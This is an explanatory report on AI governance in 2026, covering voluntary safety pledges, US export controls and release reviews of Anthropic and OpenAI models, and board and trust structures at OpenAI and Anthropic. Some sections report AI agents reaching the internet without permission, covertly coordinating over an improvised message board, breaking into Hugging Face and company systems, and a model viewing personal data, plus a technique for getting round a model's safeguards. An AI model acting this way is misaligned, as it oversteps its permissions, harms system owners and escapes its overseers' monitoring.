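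These promises are better than most of those from 2023 because they include specific steps that can be checked, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. But companies only have to publish the roadmap. The order is also a little odd, since companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committees could hold their first meetings before there is any audit to discuss.

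### When a pledge acquires legal force

A pledge to a president is probably not a contract, because the government promises nothing in return, and members of the public can't sue to enforce it. It can still gain legal force, mostly when a company repeats it to someone the law protects.

Consumer protection law is the most familiar way to hold companies to their commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, has long treated a broken promise to consumers as a possible deception. In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the resulting order.

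A false statement to customers that an independent auditor had checked a model would be a much better basis for such a case than a promise of "robust" controls, since a company can call almost anything robust. The accord would help the FTC show that the claim mattered to consumers, because it says the audits are meant to give customers confidence. But the FTC's current leaders would have to be willing to sue companies that the president has told to police themselves. State attorneys general could bring similar cases without federal approval.

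Securities law protects investors in much the same way. If a company's registration statement for a public share sale contains a falsehood that matters to investors, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. A general claim to care about safety would rarely support such a suit, but a false claim to have an outside auditor could.

A warning can also mislead investors if it presents a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors continue a suit alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found. A developer whose models have already broken into other companies' systems would therefore be unwise to tell investors only that this might happen.

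Securities law offers limited protection to people who aren't investors, because a company can satisfy it by disclosing risks frankly. According to Basu, Reuters reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce the risk.

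The government could also write the promises into its contracts. An agency buying an AI model could require an annual outside audit and cancel the contract if the developer didn't have one. If the developer knowingly lied about the audit to get paid, the False Claims Act would let the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties. On a $50 million contract where the whole payment counted as a loss, that would be $150 million before penalties. An employee who exposed the lie could sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money. This would give employees a strong reason to speak up, which none of the voluntary pledges does. But the accord's four layers don't depend on any government contract, and a developer could avoid these terms by not selling to the government.

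The most direct route is for a legislature to write the pledge into law. California did this with SB 53, which lets the state penalize a large developer for breaking the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the four layers as they stand, the law would have the same gaps. But a signatory that has agreed to have an outside auditor by December 31 can't easily tell Congress in January that outside audits are impractical, though it can still object to who would choose the auditor and what would happen after a bad report.

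## How the US government gained a say over model releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, an American developer could release a frontier model without waiting for federal approval. By the end of June, OpenAI was holding back its newest model until the administration cleared it. Congress had passed no law requiring such clearance, and President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials used orders, requests and contract terms to influence the companies, which in turn influenced some of the government's decisions.

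### A warning from Anthropic

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it was skilled at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared the model with the government and a few American technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet depends on. The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but officials did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI gave more partners access to it.

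Meanwhile, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, added developers to its voluntary program, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST said the agreements covered testing before and after release, allowed work in classified settings and let evaluators from across government take part.

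CAISI still couldn't stop a release, and its staff didn't necessarily have the cyber expertise of the national security agencies or access to classified information. Kahn describes a fight between the Commerce Department, which wanted to stay in charge, and the intelligence agencies, which wanted a share of the control.

### Ninety days, then thirty

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft, which would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony when Trump postponed it. He said he didn't want to do anything that might get in the way of America's lead over China.

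Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored the voluntary system, according to Kahn. But Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, lobbied against it at the last minute. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a license in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Semafor reported that the campaign succeeded because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to develop faster. Gizmodo also cites an explanation from Politico that too few chief executives could attend.

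On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters favored government safety testing before release.

Trump signed the order on June 2. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is nearly identical to the draft, but its access period is up to 30 days instead of 90. The opponents seem to have won a shorter review, though they had apparently wanted the order cancelled. This is fairly good evidence of influence, since both versions are public and the lobbying came between them. But the accounts of the lobbying rely on unnamed sources and describe a campaign against the order, not a request for 30 days.

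Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of how well it can hack. The government also helps developers choose the trusted partners who get early access. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer.

The order also rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The same clause was in the draft that Sacks opposed, so he must have doubted it would mean much in practice. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden note that the order sets no penalty for staying out of the voluntary process, but warn that developers who do so might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

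### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Anyone who got past all of Fable's cyber safeguards might therefore gain much of the hacking ability that Anthropic was withholding from the public.

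Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

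The concern turned out to be based on a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested in the company. They had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce never published its own evidence, so outsiders have only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

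The letter also used export law in a new way. Commerce often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that they need a license for particular exports, such as chipmaking equipment for certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the power already existed but nobody had used it this broadly. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

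Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. It had advised companies in three earlier opinions, still on its website, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

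On June 26 Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments.

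The government therefore got promises from the dispute about models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic had already offered pre-release testing for nearly two years, so some of the promises probably added little to what it was already doing. But it had made its earlier promises without a threat to its best-known products.

### OpenAI waits for clearance

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 companies. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

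OpenAI was not under orders and described the arrangement as a response to a request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It had accepted a limited preview because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

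| Model | Who restricted it | Legal force | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic; the White House then reportedly blocked wider access | None made public | From April 2026 |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export license | June 12–30 |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | Export license | June 12–30, with exemptions from June 26 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | June 26 to about July 8 |

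After June 30, the Commerce Department no longer required a license, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

### Rules that only a few companies have seen

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they presented the unpublished text to companies on August 4, three days after the deadline. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents, based on sources and other press reports. The framework covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment,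 and even the developer's staff may have limited access to it.

Smaller developers complain that they can't see rules that could affect their business. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and some companies that work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't know whether they could submit one for examination. The framework appears to exclude these models, which could help companies trying to catch up by sparing them a month's delay. But a bank or hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one the government has examined, and a developer that can't submit its model would then lose that customer, however safe the model is.

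A large developer might therefore benefit from a review that its competitors can't get, which would be an unusual way of raising rivals' costs. There is no evidence yet of how many customers care about the review, or that the large developers asked for open-weight models to be left out. Omitting them also leaves a security gap, because the framework would not cover open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are not far behind the leading American developers.

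The government has a reasonable argument for keeping the test secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the definitions, the review procedure or how officials choose trusted partners. Publishing a list of partners might help attackers find out who has the most powerful tools, but publishing the criteria for joining it would not.

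### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, but the company refused.

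On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

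The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled against the government again in August. She found that officials had acted out of a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", without any real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

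Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

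It is reasonable to suspect that the export controls were partly a punishment, given this history, the lighter treatment of GPT-5.5 and, if they are right, Anthropic's test results. But Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, which gave officials a reason to restrict it first. Two weeks later they restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, and by September Anthropic was among the companies signing Trump's accord. The Commerce Department may have had a real security concern and also been less patient with Anthropic than it would have been with a company it got along with.

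### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing, the administration forced two models off the market, which showed every other developer what could happen to a company that displeased it. On this view, OpenAI's consent two weeks later was not really voluntary.

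The think tank often criticizes Trump, but people with quite different politics agree with it on this. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Sacks had feared much the same in May.

The think tank worries most about abuse. Because the criteria are secret, officials could give one political party early access to a model and not the other, or hold up one company's model to help a competitor. They could also demand changes to what a model says. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), and that wording is vague enough to cover more than hacking. The think tank doesn't claim that any of these abuses has happened.

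The administration's case starts with its order, which does not require any developer to take part. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping America in the lead. Officials imposed the export controls under other laws, citing the danger that Chinese, Russian or other foreign military and intelligence agencies would misuse the models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. The restrictions were also brief, and officials lifted them after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

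The security argument is stronger than the argument that the system is voluntary. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials who learn on a Friday of a possible way around a model's safeguards can't wait for Congress. That urgency supports having an emergency power, but it doesn't explain why the government had to keep its reasons and its August framework secret.

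### Who had the stronger hand

A developer may voluntarily agree to delay a release because it fears a shutdown, even if officials never explicitly threaten one. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay costs a company $10 million a day and a shutdown costs $30 million a day because customers already depend on the model. A 12-day delay, like GPT-5.6's, would then cost $120 million, and an 18-day shutdown, like Fable's, would cost $540 million. A company that cared only about money would agree to the delay if it thought refusing carried more than a 22% chance of a shutdown.

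Going to court is a poor alternative for a company in this position because a frontier model may be out of date before the lawsuit ends. More than eight months after the Pentagon's designation, judges still hadn't settled whether it was lawful, whereas Anthropic got Fable back in under three weeks by negotiating. Even a developer with a good legal case therefore has reason to make a deal.

Companies had some power too. The government learned what Mythos could do from Anthropic, which says it worked closely with officials for weeks as they developed the June order. That cooperation didn't protect Anthropic from the controls that came ten days after the order was signed. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks appear to have got more from some last-minute calls, which may have shortened the review period, but that change didn't limit what Commerce could do under export law.

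It is unclear how much of this would carry over to another administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was unusual, as was a White House where a few calls could stop a signing, and a different president might have sought a law or done nothing. The public record includes only restrictions that leaked or that a company announced, so outsiders would probably not know if a developer quietly delayed a model or dropped a feature after a call from the White House.

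These negotiations also affected people who had no part in them. Customers around the world lost access to Fable overnight, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over it a "kill switch". GPT-5.6 went first to about 20 government-approved companies, while people defending smaller networks had to wait.

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want Congress to replace this system with a law. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Center would allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The bills before Congress in December would create a similar blocking power. Such a law could make it easier for officials to stop a release, but developers would know what standard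 they had to meet.

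## How developers' own governance structures have held up

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a body outside the ordinary stockholders the power to choose directors, so that someone could put the public first even when it cost money. OpenAI's structure has faced two serious tests, in November 2023 and the summer of 2026. Anthropic's has faced very little testing that outsiders could see. At Meta, Alphabet and xAI, the founders hold that power.

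### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control of both. The board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In public, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. After the staff revolt described earlier, Altman returned within five days, and of the four, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

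Some of the explanation has since emerged from a 2025 deposition in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had thought about acting for at least a year but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He thought the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

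In 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

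The nonprofit's legal power to fire Altman worked as designed, since no court reversed the decision. But the directors couldn't make the decision last, because they had no replacement whom the staff would accept and no public explanation, and they depended on employees who could leave for Microsoft. In the settlement, they did get Altman to agree to the review and to stay off the board, which he rejoined in March 2024.

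This board made avoidable mistakes, and one that had published its reasons and lined up a successor might have won. The episode therefore doesn't show that no mission-driven board can remove a popular chief executive.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The next conflict was over money. OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares, and SoftBank could have sharply cut its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025.

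The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
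- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These terms are much more specific than the law on public benefit corporations, and two public officials can enforce them. They also address one weakness seen in 2023, because Kolter no longer has to rely on Altman to learn what the company's board knows.

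The main weakness is the overlap between the boards. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors made a bad safety decision, almost the same people, acting as foundation directors, would have to decide whether to remove themselves.

The foundation also gained a larger interest in the company's success. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a decision that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost its charitable work about $13 billion. A director could worry in good faith about losing money that might cure diseases. The rule that directors consider only the mission doesn't entirely remove this worry, because the foundation spends the money on its mission.

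### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, had been suing the company since 2024. He argued that he had donated for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed that purpose and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He sought Altman's removal and up to $134 billion, which he later said should go to OpenAI's charity.

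Donors usually can't enforce a charity's purpose, but Musk's case against OpenAI reached trial. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence for a jury. The evidence included Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that claiming to be committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if OpenAI became a benefit corporation three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk was quoting selectively and had wanted a for-profit company under his own control.

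In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI therefore won without any court deciding whether it had broken its promises to its donors.

Musk was an awkward defender of OpenAI's nonprofit because he owned a competitor and had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, which OpenAI rejected. A donor with no rival business would have been more credible, but few such donors could pay for two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's lawsuit put depositions, notes and emails on the public record, and without them outsiders would know much less about the board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023.

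### What happened to the warnings in 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 tested whether a board knows enough to act, which is more basic than who has the power to fire whom. People inside OpenAI had noticed trouble well before its models broke into Hugging Face.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. This account comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times story based on the emails and interviews with staff who were not authorized to speak.

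OpenAI's own technical report adds two missed chances. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarizes the sequence:

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees warned executives about monitoring | Added no safeguards, according to the employees |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the activity |
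| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
| July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and also into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and published a report in August |

OpenAI conceded in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a fair qualification for the June alert, because security teams see many alerts and the staff on call may not have known what the other team had seen in May. It is a weaker excuse for the executives, because the employees had described the general problem to them in writing.

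*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times story, contains OpenAI's fullest reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the break-ins were accidents from one cluster of tests in May and June, run under flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes that interview, Chen said the company now monitored all its training runs and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety.

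OpenAI also gave something up by slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some frontier training. In late September, after agents had again reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

The reports describe emails to executives, not to directors, so it is unclear whether the warnings reached anyone outside management. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. If that is right, even Altman, who sits on the board, may not have had much to tell the other directors. But the board could also have received a full briefing that nobody leaked.

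The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped much here, because the models did the damage during internal tests, before any release. Its power to require safeguards might have helped, but only if the committee had known that the tests needed them. The attorneys general gave Kolter access to whatever the company's directors receive, but that does not include an email that an executive receives and never passes on to them.

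In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) calls for OpenAI's management to be replaced and its directors to be held liable if they do nothing. The published emails wouldn't be enough for an oversight suit, because they don't show what the directors knew or how they kept themselves informed. Board minutes, which a court could order OpenAI to produce, would be far better evidence.

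Two later disputes could affect whether staff will speak up next time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, which the company denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three people from its safety staff. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate.

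Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence OpenAI says it has. In their joint letter, the three warned that current employees were "afraid to speak". If that is true, directors will hear less from employees, even if the firings were justified.

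OpenAI has also postponed selling shares to the public until after 2026. Its stated reason was to put AI safety first, according to DoNews' *OpenAI被曝忽视内部安全预警致AI越界攻击* (2026). That may well be sincere, since a company preparing a share sale has strong reasons to release new products on schedule. But a listing that autumn would also have meant telling investors about the break-ins and several government investigations while its newest model was on hold. OpenAI was also reportedly planning to raise at least $30 billion privately first, so waiting would not leave it short of cash.

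### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026, and expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from a simultaneous private sale to suppliers, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company remains a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

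The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the directors to that purpose. It has up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who elect four of the company's seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders decides the other three seats through one special share, which carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Their combined shares make up roughly a tenth of the company but carry just over half of the vote. Each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion when the sale closed. They have all pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion.

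| Holder | What it decides | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote, including the other three directors | None from its special share |
| Public stockholders, and the founders' ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Employees' special shares | A few limited matters | None |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

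The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company through the directors they choose, such as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, whom they appointed in April 2026. A trustee who thought a model too dangerous to release could advise against releasing it or help to replace directors, but could not stop the release.

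Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. This keeps investors out of the choice, but no one outside the trust can easily replace bad trustees. One seat is vacant, and the four current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

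Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains; the others included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trust without an AI safety specialist can still ask whether the company followed its own rules, but it would have more trouble judging whether those rules were good enough.

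### Who can overrule the trust

The trust Anthropic announced in 2023 allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangement as an attempt to fine-tune the company's governance, and the stockholder provision was a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the listing gave the founders the power to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders' special share expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained members of their company for 90 days, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary stockholders.

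If the four directors chosen by the trust voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, they would have a majority of the board, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their CEO's dismissal, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees would have a formal way to overrule the trust. This would be more orderly, but it would leave the trust weaker against the people it might need to restrain. In defense of this arrangement, guardians can misjudge their mission, as Fried and Reiter argue, and investors would probably not have accepted a trust that no one could overrule.

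Suppliers have no general voting rights but can apply pressure in other ways. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Any director considering a long delay to a model would have to take those bills into account, regardless of who elected that director. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence policy.

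Anthropic has made some costly choices, such as refusing the Pentagon's terms and limiting access to Mythos Preview. As far as outsiders know, its executives made these choices, so the choices are better evidence about the founders than about the trust. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while rivals carried on. No trustee publicly objected. The trustees may have agreed with the argument, which is a serious one, or objected in private.

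### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is better evidence than a speech of what a company knows, because investors can sue over what it leaves out. But the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Besides warning of existential risks, the company told investors that its models' abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model gained administrator access and looked at someone's personal information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's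 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the filing unusually candid and adds that Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down the danger. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making models behave as a fairly ordinary problem. He also thinks Anthropic understates how much money it would give up for safety. The two readings are compatible, because the filing is candid for a share offering but more guarded than what Anthropic's founders have said elsewhere.

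Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is really about securities law, which requires companies to disclose only what could hurt the share price.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that holders of the company's ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. It also describes the company as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that can exempt it from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

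The listing did strengthen investors in one way, by making it easier to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. The stake they need to sue fell from around $28 billion, at the offer price, to $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the price on the day the sale closed. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. Investors who lose patience are more likely to sue to protect profit than to protect the company's purpose of benefiting humanity.

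### Founders who answer to themselves

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had dropped that status without announcing it, and his lawyers still described it as a benefit corporation in court a year later. At the time, he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its purpose. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk controls a majority of SpaceX's votes.

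xAI did not need any official's approval to stop being a public benefit corporation, because it had never held charitable assets. OpenAI, by contrast, had to negotiate with two attorneys general for months. A public benefit corporation needs only its owners' consent to become an ordinary one, so the status gives outsiders little protection when one person controls the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Proposals to give every Meta share one vote have repeatedly won most of the outside shareholders' votes and still failed. A founder with this much control can put safety ahead of profit for years, or profit ahead of safety, because no investor can remove him.

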